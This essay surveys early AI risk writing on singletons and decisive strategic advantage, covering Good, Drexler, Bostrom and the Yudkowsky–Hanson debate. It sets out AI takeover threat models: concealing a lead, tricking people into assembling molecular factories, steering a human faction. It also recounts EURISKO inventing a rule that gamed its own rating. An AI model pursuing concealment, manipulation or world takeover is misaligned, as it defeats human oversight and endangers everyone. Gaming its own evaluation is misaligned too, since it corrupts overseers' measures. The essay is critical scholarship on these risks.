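# Decisive strategic advantage and singleton stories in early AI risk writing

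## What a singleton and a decisive strategic advantage are

Much of the early writing on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence tells versions of one story. A group builds an AI system good enough to help with AI research. The research speeds up, the improved system speeds it up again, and the group gets far ahead of everyone else in the field. The group keeps this quiet and uses the system to make money, design weapons or win political influence. By the time outsiders understand what has happened, they can no longer stop it, and the group or its AI ends up in charge of the world.

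Most discussion of this story uses two terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A singleton is the state of the world at the end of the story, with one power on top and no rivals. To get there, the leading group first needs a decisive strategic advantage, which is a superiority large enough to take over everything.

### The two terms

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) borrowed the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with one member. He used it for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory.

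Because a singleton is a single decision-maker only "at the highest level", it may contain many people and organisations pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does. Bostrom imagined a machine that enforces a few background conditions and that people hardly notice from day to day. A singleton could also wipe out the civilisation it takes over, according to the *Singleton* entry in the wiki of the discussion site LessWrong.

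The definition of a singleton doesn't specify who rules or how they gained power. A world dictatorship can qualify, as can a democratic world republic or a superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds human ability in virtually all intellectual tasks. Bostrom also allowed for a moral code that tells its followers to favour one another. Once enough people follow it and can check on each other, holdouts do better by joining, and eventually the whole world follows one set of rules without any conquest. A government of the entire Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. The United Nations is far from being a singleton because it cannot overrule a great power.

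The alternative to a singleton is a multipolar outcome, in which several powers or AI systems hold comparable strength.

"Decisive strategic advantage" came later, in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on the book, explained that he meant a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. That level depends on the period. According to the EA Forum's wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction. A state with a large nuclear arsenal can ruin its enemies without being able to rule them, because they can hit back.

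One reader in Grace's group proposed the Spanish conquests in the Americas as a clear case of a decisive strategic advantage, since Cortés and Pizarro each brought down an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others answered that the Spaniards had seized the local rulers, carried diseases to which the population had no immunity, and gathered many local allies. These objections don't quite rule out the example, because Bostrom's definition includes "other" advantages besides technology, but they do show that steel and gunpowder were only part of the explanation.

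### A position and a lasting order

A decisive strategic advantage is something an actor has at a particular moment, while a singleton is a lasting arrangement. Either can exist without the other.

The early Cold War is the usual example of an advantage that nobody used. For some years the United States could strike the Soviet Union with atomic weapons without expecting a comparable reply. Govind Pimpale recounts in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that several hawks, including senior officers, argued for attacking before that changed. Eisenhower refused, saying, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets," and the United States let its advantage lapse. That advantage may not have been decisive. One of the readers in Grace's group pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942,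 so losing a few cities might not have defeated it.

The holder of a decisive strategic advantage might also choose to give it away. In one short scenario in the forum post *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a state reaches superintelligence first and could dominate everyone, but its government uses the AI to give all people a roughly equal say in the future.

A singleton can also arise by treaty. In another scenario from the same post, the nuclear powers agree to put all frontier AI development in one inspected complex, and the superintelligence they build there serves their joint wishes from then on. The post lists this as a multipolar outcome because no nation dominates the others. By Bostrom's definition it looks more like a singleton, since one joint agency shapes the rest of history and nothing outside it can interfere.

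Pimpale prefers a definition that combines ability and will. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage only if it could stop all others from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and might plausibly choose to do so. A weapon that would kill 99 percent of humanity could then count as a decisive strategic advantage for a terrorist group but not for a democracy. This definition makes sense for assessing threats. Bostrom's separation of ability from will works better for reading the older texts, because a story can include good reasons why a project *could* take over but hardly any why it *would*.

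### Who holds the power

In some versions of the story, the AI takes power for itself, against its makers' wishes. In others, it obeys people who use it to take power. The difference matters for prevention because a reliably obedient AI would rule out an AI takeover but would also give a would-be dictator what they need.

Even if people stay in command of an AI, they may not be the people who built it. Grace notes that Bostrom distinguishes the size of the group that builds an AI from the size of the group that controls it. For example, thousands of engineers could build a system that three executives control.

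She adds that AI systems could together become far more capable than the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because capability becomes a strategic advantage only when a single agent directs it. If a company sells its system to thousands of buyers and each copy works for its buyer, the copies will pursue different goals, much as the buyers did before.

The two kinds of takeover might be hard to tell apart from the outside. In a comment under Grace's summary, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, suggested that an AI takeover could look like a world war between human factions rather than robots fighting humans. One faction would take its strategic advice from the AI, and the AI would be in charge when the war ended.

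### Good's argument and the speed of takeoff

Why would anyone expect a single group to get so far ahead? The oldest part of the answer comes from the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
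2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", and it would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good believed that human survival depended on building such a machine early, and he thought someone would probably do so within the twentieth century. He gave only half a sentence to the condition that the machine be docile. In *Technological Singularity*, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) complained that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that such a machine would not be humanity's tool.

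In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument so that critics could see what they had to deny. His premises are that human-level AI will come before long, that AI beyond the most intelligent human ("AI+") will follow soon after, and that AI as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse ("AI++") will follow soon after that. By "soon after" he meant within decades, which he considered cautious. Each premise assumes that no "defeater" intervenes, meaning a disaster, a lack of desire to go on, or active prevention.

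Good's reasoning shows that each machine could design a better one, but not how much better, and his wording makes this gap easy to miss. If every generation improves on the last by 10 percent, the machines are about 117 times as capable as at the start after fifty generations and continue to improve, which is an explosion. But if the first redesign adds half of the original capability, the next adds a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on, there is no explosion. Every machine is still better than the one before, as Good says, but none ever reaches twice the starting level.

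Chalmers describes a "speed explosion", which could happen without any gain in intelligence. If computer speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers run on those computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months, so the infinite series would take four years in total. Chalmers notes that infinite speed is physically impossible, but he thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits, so speeds could rise a long way before the process stops.

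Later writers use "intelligence explosion" to mean rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence. In his 2014 book, Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. Usage has since changed, and writers such as Pimpale call a takeoff of months to years slow.

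Good wrote about machines but not about who would own them. An intelligence explosion might happen in a hundred laboratories at once, all trading results, so a story with one winner needs an explanation of how a single project gets ahead and stays ahead. A project here is any group building advanced AI, whether a company, a team inside one, or a state programme. The front-runner is the project furthest along. Its lead is how far ahead it is in time, and the gap is how far ahead it is in capability at a given moment.

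The same lead in time can produce very different gaps in capability, though people often conflate the two. If two projects follow the same path six months apart, the leader is about 1.2 times as capable as its rival when capability doubles every two years, and 64 times as capable when it doubles every month. Takeoff speed therefore matters a great deal to the argument, because a short delay may leave a rival hopelessly behind in a fast takeoff but makes little difference in a slow one.

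### Seven steps from research to rule

The full story needs seven things to happen:

1. Acceleration: the project's AI speeds up the project's own research. How much faster can research go before something other than intelligence, such as computing power or experiments, holds it back?
2. Gap: the front-runner becomes far more capable than its rivals. Why do they not speed up as well, or copy it?
3. Concealment: outsiders do not find out how far ahead it is until too late. Who would have to keep the secret?
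4. Conversion: the project turns its AI's abilities into money, weapons or influence. How does a clever system in a data centre come to have power over people and territory?
5. Weak resistance: governments, competitors and the public fail to stop it. Why do they not use the power they already have?
6. Control: a single agent, whether a group of people or the AI itself, directs what the system does. Whose wishes does it carry out?
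7. Permanence: the winner keeps its power for good. What prevents a later rival, revolt or split?

The story fails if any step fails. If secrets leak and rivals catch up, the project has no lead to exploit. It may also fail to convert its lead into power. Pimpale notes that a new weapon may require power supplies and slow physical experiments, and that fitting it into an existing military is difficult. Resistance is not weak if the victims can still retaliate after the first strike. And a project that defeats all its rivals but then splits over who gives the orders has not founded a singleton.

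A writer can sometimes get past a break in the story, but only by adding to the plot. In one scenario from *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, other countries discover a secret project before it has a decisive advantage. The project offers them token concessions, they underestimate the danger, and it uses the extra months to finish. Because concealment has at least partly failed, the project's success depends more on weak resistance from the other countries.

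A long chain of steps is also less likely than it feels. If each of the seven steps had a 90 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, the whole story would have about a 48 percent chance. At 70 percent a step, it would have about an 8 percent chance. But one step can make others more likely. A very large gap makes conversion easier and resistance harder, so somebody convinced of an enormous gap may reasonably assign high probabilities to several of the other steps. This explains much of the disagreement between the texts.

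### The main texts by date

- 1986: *Engines of Creation*, in which the engineer K. Eric Drexler discusses what a "leading force" in nanotechnology and AI could do.
- 2005: Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?*, which wrote up remarks he had published in 2002.
- 2008: a debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson on whether one project could outgrow the world.
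- 2013: *Racing to the precipice*, a mathematical model of competing AI teams.
- 2014: Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.
- From the mid-2010s: Yudkowsky's idea of a pivotal act, an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. Often this means using a limited AI to stop anyone from building a dangerous one.
- 2017: *Life 3.0* by the physicist Max Tegmark, which opens with the tale of a secretive group called the Omega team.
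- 2018 and 2019: arguments about whether a front-runner could win without a sudden jump in capability.
- 2024 to 2026: newer scenarios, among them *AI 2027*, and the record of what AI developers did with the leads they had.

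## Drexler's leading force and Bostrom's singleton, 1986 to 2006

K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) is mainly about nanotechnology, the building of machines out of individual molecules. Its central idea is the assembler, a machine that would put atoms together according to a design. A replicating assembler could copy itself, so one machine could grow into a factory without human labour. Nobody has built one. Drexler expected assemblers to arrive alongside AI systems that do engineering, and he thought the first power to have both could overtake all the others.

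### Why the first power could overtake the rest

Drexler's main example of automated engineering was EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat at Stanford that tried out rules of thumb, rated the results and invented new rules. In 1981 Lenat entered it in the national tournament of a naval war game that had two hundred pages of rules for designing a fleet. The program designed fleets and fought them against each other in a simulator every night, and Lenat threw out the bad designs and guided the program each morning. He credited himself with about 60 percent of the result. The fleet won every round, though the other players had laughed at it. Lenat won again in 1982 under changed rules, but did not enter in 1983 because the sponsors said they would cancel the competition if he won a third time.

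The game suited EURISKO because a simulator could quickly show which of two fleets was better. Most engineers have to build things and see how they break. Drexler attributed this to the unpredictability of ordinary materials, since tiny cracks weaken a metal in ways that nobody can calculate. Assemblers, he argued, would make objects to exact specifications, so designers could calculate much of what they now test. They could run the remaining experiments a million at a time on microscopic equipment. His case for acceleration therefore depends on nanotechnology as well as on AI, because without assemblers, slow experiments would hold the AI engineers back.

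Drexler estimated how fast thinking machines could be by comparing brains with electronics. Signals travel about a million times faster in wires than in nerves, so he supposed that a brainlike machine could think about a million times faster than a person. He pictured such a machine as a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug that would draw fifteen megawatts and do a year of a human engineer's work every ten seconds. He called the comparison crude, partly because a synapse does more than a switch.

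At that speed, a rival one day behind the leader is behind by about 2,700 years of engineering. Drexler wrote that countries could once lag by several years and still keep a rough military balance, but that with replicators or advanced AI "a lag of a single day could be fatal." This assumes that the leader is already running at full speed and can turn designs into hardware almost at once. He also expected progress to stop at a plateau, when technology reached the limits set by natural law. A rival left alone would eventually reach the same plateau, so the gap would last only if the leader used it to hold rivals back.

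A lead gained before the speed-up would give much less advantage. In a scenario from "Policy and Prospects", a chapter of the 1991 book *Unbounding the Future* by Drexler, Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, Japan builds the first molecular manipulator and keeps its methods secret, but this hardly slows anyone else down. A French laboratory soon builds an assembler on different principles, and the United States follows a year later. The blocs then start secret military programmes, and their strategists keep finding ways that a technologically superior power could safely strike first. The scenario stops with negotiations and weapons development advancing at about the same pace.

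In Drexler's account, self-replicating manufacturing would let the leader turn its designs into overwhelming amounts of equipment. He also expected resistance to be weak. Nuclear weapons can destroy armies but cannot occupy territory or govern people, so a disarmed population still has some hope of resisting. But he thought an aggressor with nanotechnology and AI could rule or exterminate even "a nation of Gandhis", and that totalitarian states with such machines would need neither workers nor soldiers, so strikes and mutinies would achieve little.

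### What Drexler wanted the leader to do

Drexler called whoever develops assemblers first the "leading force". He presumed one or more governments would control it, and in 1986 he thought the democracies together held that position. He asked what a leading force with good intentions should do.

Even a careful leader would face a dangerous period, because a destructive replicator is much easier to design than a defence against it, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system. To get through this period, the leading force would keep its replicators behind walls or in space. It would give the public "limited assemblers" that make only what they are programmed to make. Researchers would get sealed, thumb-sized laboratories that destroy their contents if anyone tries to open them. The leader could also destroy the records of how it made the first assemblers.

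Drexler described hiding these records as a delaying tactic. Meanwhile the leader would develop "active shields", automated defences that seek out dangerous replicators somewhat as white blood cells seek out germs. Engineers a million times faster than people would do a million years of human engineering on the shields in one year.

Drexler was confident in the shields partly because he expected the leading force to have no serious opponents. He admitted that the outcome of an open arms race between powers with assemblers would be hard to predict. But he thought the leading force would probably have an overwhelming advantage before such a race began, and would use it to ensure that nobody caught up. The shields would then have to stop only what an attacker could gather in secret.

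Drexler rejected conquest as a way of stopping research, because it would mean occupying hostile nuclear powers and nobody could be sure that the conqueror would restrain itself afterwards. He also wanted the leader to avoid threatening any government's control over its own territory. These positions are hard to reconcile, since it is unclear how the democracies could have stopped the Soviet Union from catching up without interfering in Soviet laboratories.

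The other strategies Drexler considered seemed worse to him. A national ban would hand the lead to another country. A worldwide ban would have no natural cutoff, since ordinary biochemistry and computing lead to the dangerous technologies in small steps, and inspectors could not find software or microscopic machines. Sharing everything with the Soviet Union might produce a balance of power, but it would be unstable if whoever attacked first would win. He therefore wanted the democracies to keep their lead, be as open as they could, and offer the Soviets a part in the work.

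Secrecy plays only a limited part in this plan. The leader would keep secret the details of how it made the first assemblers, but Drexler doubted that democracies could make a major breakthrough in perfect secrecy, because too many people would work on it for too many years. He thought Soviet intelligence would find out and might advise an attack while there was still time. But he also worried that no inspector could rule out a breakthrough by "some hacker in a basement". Both could be true if only large programmes leak, though a hacker would hardly have the resources Drexler expected of a leading force.

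To control AI, Drexler looked mostly to institutions such as courts, a free press, and checks and balances, and he hoped that AI systems could check one another. He believed that people could make AI trustworthy "at least by human standards". Lenat's program EURISKO gave some reason for doubt. One of the rules it invented reached the highest possible rating by claiming a share of the credit for every valuable new conjecture. Lenat added rules to remove such parasites, but his system was slow enough to inspect each morning.

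Drexler did not want permanent world rule. He wrote that only an immensely powerful world state could stop AI research everywhere and forever, a solution he considered horrifying. But a leader that let nobody catch up and ran a permanent automated shield would come close to what Bostrom later called a singleton.

### Bostrom's route to the singleton

Bostrom read and cited Drexler, but he arrived at the idea of a singleton largely because he worried about evolution. In *Re: List of Zone Barriers*, a mailing-list post from September 1998, he defined a singleton as a power without external competition, constrained only by physical nature and its own standards. His "singleton thesis" then was that a permanent singleton would form in the "non-distant future". Two months later, in *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, he wrote that he was still looking for a really good definition. He explained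 that the idea had more to do with global efficiency than with a single mind, and he left open what the world would be efficient *for*.

In his 2005 note, Bostrom wrote up remarks from the appendix of *Existential Risks* (2002), his paper on threats that could end Earth-originating intelligent life or drastically and permanently limit its potential. The appendix describes a slow decline. Digital minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so they could evolve very fast. Some, which Bostrom called hobbyists, would spend part of their resources on things people value that bring no competitive advantage, while others would put everything into growth.

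Suppose two groups start out equal, and one grows by 10 percent a year while the other grows by 9 percent because it spends the difference on music. After 500 years the first group is almost a hundred times as large as the second. If everyone respects property rights, the musicians merely become a tiny minority, but otherwise the larger group may take what they have. A society could protect people with such hobbies by taxing those without them, but it would then lose ground to societies without the tax. Bostrom concluded that the protection might work only if there were just one independent agent at the highest level. He offered the argument, which does not involve any project winning a race, as a "suggestive narrative" and not as a proof.

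Elsewhere in the same paper, however, Bostrom treated a single winner as a disaster. In one scenario, somebody copies a human mind into a computer, and the copy learns to improve itself. If this happens suddenly, the copy becomes superhuman while everyone else remains roughly human, and it can invent new technologies and stop others from following. In another, a small group controls the first superintelligence, chooses its goals and forms a repressive world government. Bostrom sketched acceleration, gap and conversion here, but only if the rise is sudden. He left out concealment and didn't examine how governments might resist.

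The paper also argues for using force to prevent a catastrophe. Bostrom thought that if one laboratory had an assembler, others were close behind, and no defence against replicators existed yet, responsible states should regulate the technology and press every other state to join them. He thought they should attack those that refused, as a last resort. He did not discuss what to do if a refusing state had nuclear weapons, a problem that was Drexler's main practical objection to suppression by force.

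### What a singleton could fix, and what could go wrong

In the 2005 note, Bostrom collected very different arrangements under one name. Besides the world republic, the dictatorship, the superintelligent machine and the shared moral code, he included a world in which all advanced cultures independently arrive at the same values. What they have in common is an ability to solve global coordination problems, where every party would gain from restraint but none can safely go first. He listed four:

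- Arms races, which are expensive even if no war follows.
- A race to colonise space, in which the competitors burn up resources that everyone could have used. He took this from a model by Robin Hanson.
- Extreme inequality, if one state, elite group or individual gets a decisive technological advantage and uses it to harm everyone else or take enormous resources.
- Evolution towards a terrible future, as in the 2002 appendix.

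The third problem is a takeover. Bostrom noted that the winners might form a singleton of their own. He suggested that a singleton created beforehand could share the benefits more fairly, and that people might therefore want one to prevent a worse one.

These problems may not all need a singleton, since states have managed some arms races by treaty. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a conference paper that Bostrom cited on arms races, Mark Gubrud described a middle way that combines arms control, verification and collective security. But he thought such arrangements could collapse if nations kept threatening one another, and that the world would ultimately need an integrated security system. A useful test in Bostrom's 2002 paper is how much cheating the world can survive. Rules against ozone-destroying chemicals can work even if some factories ignore them, but a single violation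 of rules against self-replicating weapons might be fatal. The case for a singleton is therefore much stronger for those weapons than for most global problems.

Bostrom wrote that the main danger of a singleton is that if it goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad. Today a state that ruins its economy may lose ground to competitors, and some of its people can leave. Foreign inventions reach it, foreign armies may intervene, and reformers can point to better-run countries. None of this could help under a bad singleton, because there would be no outside world. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies within it as a safeguard. That would help only while the people or machines in charge tolerated the variety, and a government that is going bad has an obvious reason to stop tolerating it.

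Bostrom also wrote that some singletons would add a layer of bureaucracy, and that an attempt to create one by force could start a war with powers still able to fight back. He added that trying to prevent one could be dangerous too in some circumstances.

### Will one form?

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He thought this more likely true than not. The hypothesis is weaker than his 1998 thesis because it doesn't require the singleton to be permanent or to come soon.

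A technological lead is one of several routes to a singleton that Bostrom described. Citing Drexler, he wrote that an agency with a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology could use it to keep others from catching up. He covered this route in only two sentences, assuming the lead without explaining how the agency would get it, hide it or turn it into power. Support for a singleton could also grow gradually as global problems became more pressing, or quickly after a catastrophe. He gave the examples of the League of Nations and the United Nations, which followed the two world wars. Shared values or a self-enforcing moral code could produce a singleton with no leader. His judgment that a singleton is "more likely than not" covers all these routes, so it isn't an estimate of the chance that one project takes over the world.

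Bostrom argued that surveillance, mind control and other security technologies might let a singleton suppress every internal challenge and last forever. Combined with his hypothesis that a singleton will eventually form, this suggests a stronger argument than any he spelled out. If a singleton has a 5 percent chance of forming in each century and never dissolves, the chance that one exists is about 40 percent after a thousand years and 92 percent after five thousand. The calculation fails if the odds per century shrink over time, for example because settlers spread beyond the reach of any single power. And if singletons break up as empires do, the formation of one may not have lasting effects.

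Bostrom also argued from history that people have moved from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and more recently to regional alliances and international institutions. Extrapolating this trend, he wrote, "points to the creation of a singleton."

The trend is real over thousands of years, but the last items on the list differ from the earlier ones. A nation state can tax and overrule its cities, while most international bodies depend on members who can refuse to pay or leave. These bodies show growing cooperation, but they don't add a new top level of command. The number of independent states has also risen since the Second World War, as the colonial empires and then the Soviet Union broke up. The United Nations began with 51 members and now has 193.

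Extending the trend to a single power raises a further problem. Small groups often merged because they faced a common enemy or because a stronger neighbour conquered them. The last merger would have no outside enemy to encourage it, and would-be conquerors such as Napoleon and Hitler drove other powers into alliances against them. Bostrom's common dangers could replace the common enemy, but his two examples are weak support. Both world wars led to new institutions, but none that could overrule the great powers. The trend therefore makes larger political units plausible without showing that the number will fall to one. A large enough technological gap could still produce a single power, but that would be a result of the gap rather than the trend.

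Bostrom named cryptography as one technology that might work against a singleton, because its wider use could make strong central control harder as more of life and business moved online. Encryption can hide a message or a payment from the authorities, which would help an opposition to organise. It does much less to hide a factory or an army, and a government that controls people's devices can read messages before the devices encrypt them. It would do little against a singleton based on values that everyone already shares, and Bostrom limited his remark to centralised singletons. Encryption could also help a project gain power by hiding its plans and results from outsiders who might otherwise stop it.

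## The 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson on whether one project could outgrow the world

In his 2005 note, Bostrom assumed a technological lead without explaining how anyone would get it. In November and December 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, about whether a single project could get that far ahead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). "Foom" is their slang for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly.

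Both men expected machines to make the world change much faster. Hanson estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting and about every 1,000 years once they farmed, and that it now doubles about every 15 years. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson thought the most likely cause was brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it as software. He called these emulations "ems".

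Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about whether growth from AI would be local. Yudkowsky thought that one AI in one project could outgrow everyone else combined, while Hanson thought the whole economy would accelerate more or less together.

### A company that improves its own tools

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It asks a venture capitalist for millions to fund repeated rounds of improvement. It plans to sell a few minor patents but keep the main advances to itself until its costs are low enough for it to suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

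UberTool's plan involves accelerating progress, a lead over rivals and secrecy, but no AI. Hanson asked why anyone who would laugh at the company should believe the same story about a small team with a clever program.

Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team built a working hypertext system, and in 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and email. Few people have ever understood a coming technology so early or in such detail. Yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools never made it radically productive, even at making tools. Hanson doubted that a trip to the future to see modern software would have helped much. He argued that good tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a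 large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was never closed, because better tools helped the engineers with parts of their work but did not improve their brains, which still had to produce every further improvement. He made a related point about factories, where automating one operation brings only a marginal gain while people still do the others. Even a tool that does a fifth of a job instantly makes the whole job only 25 percent faster.

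### How Yudkowsky's AI would pull ahead

In Yudkowsky's account, natural selection built human brains but did not itself improve. People then used those brains to develop science and technology, and each discovery made others easier, but none redesigned the brain. An AI that could rewrite its own methods would not have this limit, because if it found a better way to search for improvements, it could use that in its next search. Yudkowsky expected this feedback loop either to stall quickly or to produce explosive growth. He thought steady growth at a pace people could follow was unlikely, because it would require diminishing returns to cancel the feedback almost exactly.

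Yudkowsky (2007) had given a physical analogy in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter drafted for Bostrom and Cirkovic's (2008) collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In a nuclear pile, each split atom releases neutrons that may split others. Similarly, if each improvement to an AI leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, a single improvement sets off a chain of about 1,700 and the process dies out. At 1.0006, the expected length of the chain is infinite. Progress could therefore look slow for years and then speed up suddenly after only a small advance by the researchers.

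The analogy shows that a threshold is possible, but it doesn't show that AI research has one. If returns diminish, as they may in Good's argument, the average could start above one and soon fall below it.

Yudkowsky argued in his closing summary that one project could outgrow the world because a well-designed mind would need much less data and computing power than a human one. A few programmers could teach it at first, and later it could learn from the internet. He also doubted that AI projects could trade much of what their systems had learned, because knowledge stored in one design might be useless in another. The fastest feedback would therefore happen inside a single machine, while trade between projects would still proceed at human speed.

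Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would still hold if the AI's rise took two years rather than days. He said little about concealment, though two years is a long time to hide something. In the fast version, the AI would hardly need to hide, because people would already have lost by the time they understood what was happening.

Yudkowsky's chapter also describes how a program could gain physical power. The AI works out how proteins fold, designs some that act as simple machinery, and orders the matching DNA from laboratories by email. It then pays or tricks someone into mixing the deliveries. The result is a primitive molecular factory that builds better ones. Yudkowsky guessed that this would take about a week, or 19,500 years of thinking for an AI that runs a million times faster than a person. With such factories, the AI could rearrange the solar system unopposed, so conversion, weak resistance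 and permanence all follow from this one technology. He admitted that a cleverer mind than his might find a better plan. AI programs have since learned to predict the structure of most proteins, but the plan required more than that, and no molecular factory has followed.

### Why Hanson expected the gains to spread

Hanson listed conditions that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The lead is larger if a few crucial design choices matter more than many small ones, if past wins make future wins easier, or if the first competitor to reach a resource can seize and hold it. The lead is smaller if competitors copy each other, follow shared standards, or buy supplies from one another.

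Yudkowsky accepted every item on the list and added some of his own, including how quickly a competitor can turn its output into better means of production. He also pointed out that an AI could take over poorly defended computers across the internet and then defend them against other AIs. Hanson and Yudkowsky largely agreed about which factors mattered, but expected AI to score very differently on them.

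Hanson thought innovations had leaked to competitors more easily over the course of history. The earliest form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of its competitors, and humans far surpassed the other apes. But the first farmers did not take over the world, and neither did the first factory owners, because others could see what they were doing and copy it. Hanson expected information about AI to leak at least as easily.

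Hanson also thought that futurists had a habit of imagining self-sufficient things. In a 1999 essay that he reposted during the debate, his examples included space colonies that import nothing and Drexler's factories in a box. He noted that a self-sufficient colony would be easier to build in Antarctica than in space, yet hardly anyone wants to build one there. Small isolated groups become more capable over time, but so do groups that trade, and the trading groups start far ahead. A project that isolated itself to protect its secrets would lose access to everyone else's inventions.

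Yudkowsky replied that isolation had worked well in computing. He argued that ordinary computers did their own calculations rather than sending them to distant specialised machines, even though sending information cost almost nothing. Hanson answered that this arrangement suited the conditions of the time, which might change. Those conditions have since changed, and much of the world's heavy computing now takes place in remote data centres. AI in particular runs on specialised chips that few users own.

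The debate rested on a disagreement about what intelligence consists of. Yudkowsky looked for deep insights into the design of minds. Hanson thought most of the value lay in content, a huge stock of particular knowledge and skills. He admired Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat, the creator of EURISKO, had people enter common-sense facts by hand. Lenat had concluded from EURISKO that programs learn slowly because they know so little, and Hanson agreed. If intelligence is mostly content, a brilliant new design gives its inventor only a small part of what an intelligent system needs.

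In his closing summary, Hanson estimated that Yudkowsky's scenario required an AI's capability to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week, or one doubling every two and a half hours. He said that hardly any specialist in AI or economic growth would predict this. The estimate applies to the fast version of the scenario. If the same growth took two years, capability would double every eleven days, which is still astonishing but not far beyond the next growth rate that Hanson's historical pattern suggests.

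Hanson returned to the question in 2014, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and said he still could not see how one project could outgrow the world. He argued that "intelligence" is a name for being good at many mental tasks, each of which draws on many separate modules. To become much better at everything, a system would need thousands of better modules, which the rest of the world is already trying as hard as it can to make. A project with a thousandth of the world's software talent would have to be a thousand times as productive per person just to keep pace with everyone else. He compared believers in a local intelligence explosion to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that industry is coming and will involve iron and coal, and who might picture a blacksmith forging an "industry" and waving it in the town square until everybody bowed.

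Hanson made one exception, for brain emulation. An emulation that almost works is nearly useless, so a team that solved the last problem could gain a great deal at once. He had already conceded in 2008 that if computers were cheap enough by then, such a team could become enormously rich and use the money as it liked.

### What would count as evidence

Hanson wanted to use concepts that economists had tested on many past cases. He could not recall any small team that had suddenly gained great power through tools that improved each other, and a clear example would have counted against his view. Yudkowsky thought a mind able to redesign itself differed too much from farming or industry for their growth rates to be much help in predicting its growth. He preferred to reason from causes, though this left him less data to check his conclusions against.

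Yudkowsky and Hanson drew opposite lessons from human evolution. Yudkowsky thought it showed that a fairly small change in brain design can put one species in charge of the planet. Hanson thought the important change was that humans could learn from each other, so innovations accumulated across a whole population. If Hanson is right, humans rose by sharing innovations, which fits his view of AI better than Yudkowsky's. But ideas spread freely among humans and hardly at all to other species, such as chimpanzees, so the example leaves open whether rival AI projects would share in the leading project's innovations.

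In a 2013 technical report, Yudkowsky tried to make the dispute easier to settle. He asked how much thinking ability a mind gains by using its present ability to improve itself, and proposed that each side write down the curve it assumed for these gains. Anyone could then check which curves the history of brains, chess programs and computer chips already ruled out. He presented this as an open problem.

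### A one-day lead and a self-fulfilling war

In "Total Nano Domination", Yudkowsky imagined a world that already has advanced nanotechnology, where one state learns to run human researchers as software a day before anyone else. Within an hour, the emulated researchers might upgrade themselves to 100,000 times human speed, enough to do more than eleven years of work every hour. An hour later they reach a million times human speed and begin to improve their own intelligence. The state could publish its methods and let everyone join in, but it would have to trust that none of its partners was hiding a trick that made their emulations ten times faster.

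This assumes almost instant manufacturing, as does Drexler's warning about a lag of a single day. Yudkowsky acknowledged that if emulation arrived gradually, the first emulations might have no spare computing power to use.

Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts, very much doubted that an American or Chinese president who understood the situation would leave such a technology to a private company. He also saw a problem in Hanson's hope that ordinary people could live off their investments while ems did the work. This would require ems that reliably obey, and a government with a large population of such ems could also use them to disarm its rivals and set up a singleton.

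Hanson replied in "Total Tech Wars" that people can describe any big technology as a war. Because some gain more than others, each side can decide that the other wants total victory, and then refuse to share and silence dissent at home. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, because one substantial group that believes in a total war can force everyone else to fight it. He pointed to the many wasteful projects that governments had justified as necessary to win a technological race. He thought it would be far better for em companies to seek ordinary profits and let themselves depend on each other.

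Yudkowsky objected to the phrase "total tech war", which he considered inflammatory and inaccurate, since one side could win everything without any fighting. He distinguished three cases:

- Progress is smooth enough that nobody wins everything, even if the competitors share nothing.
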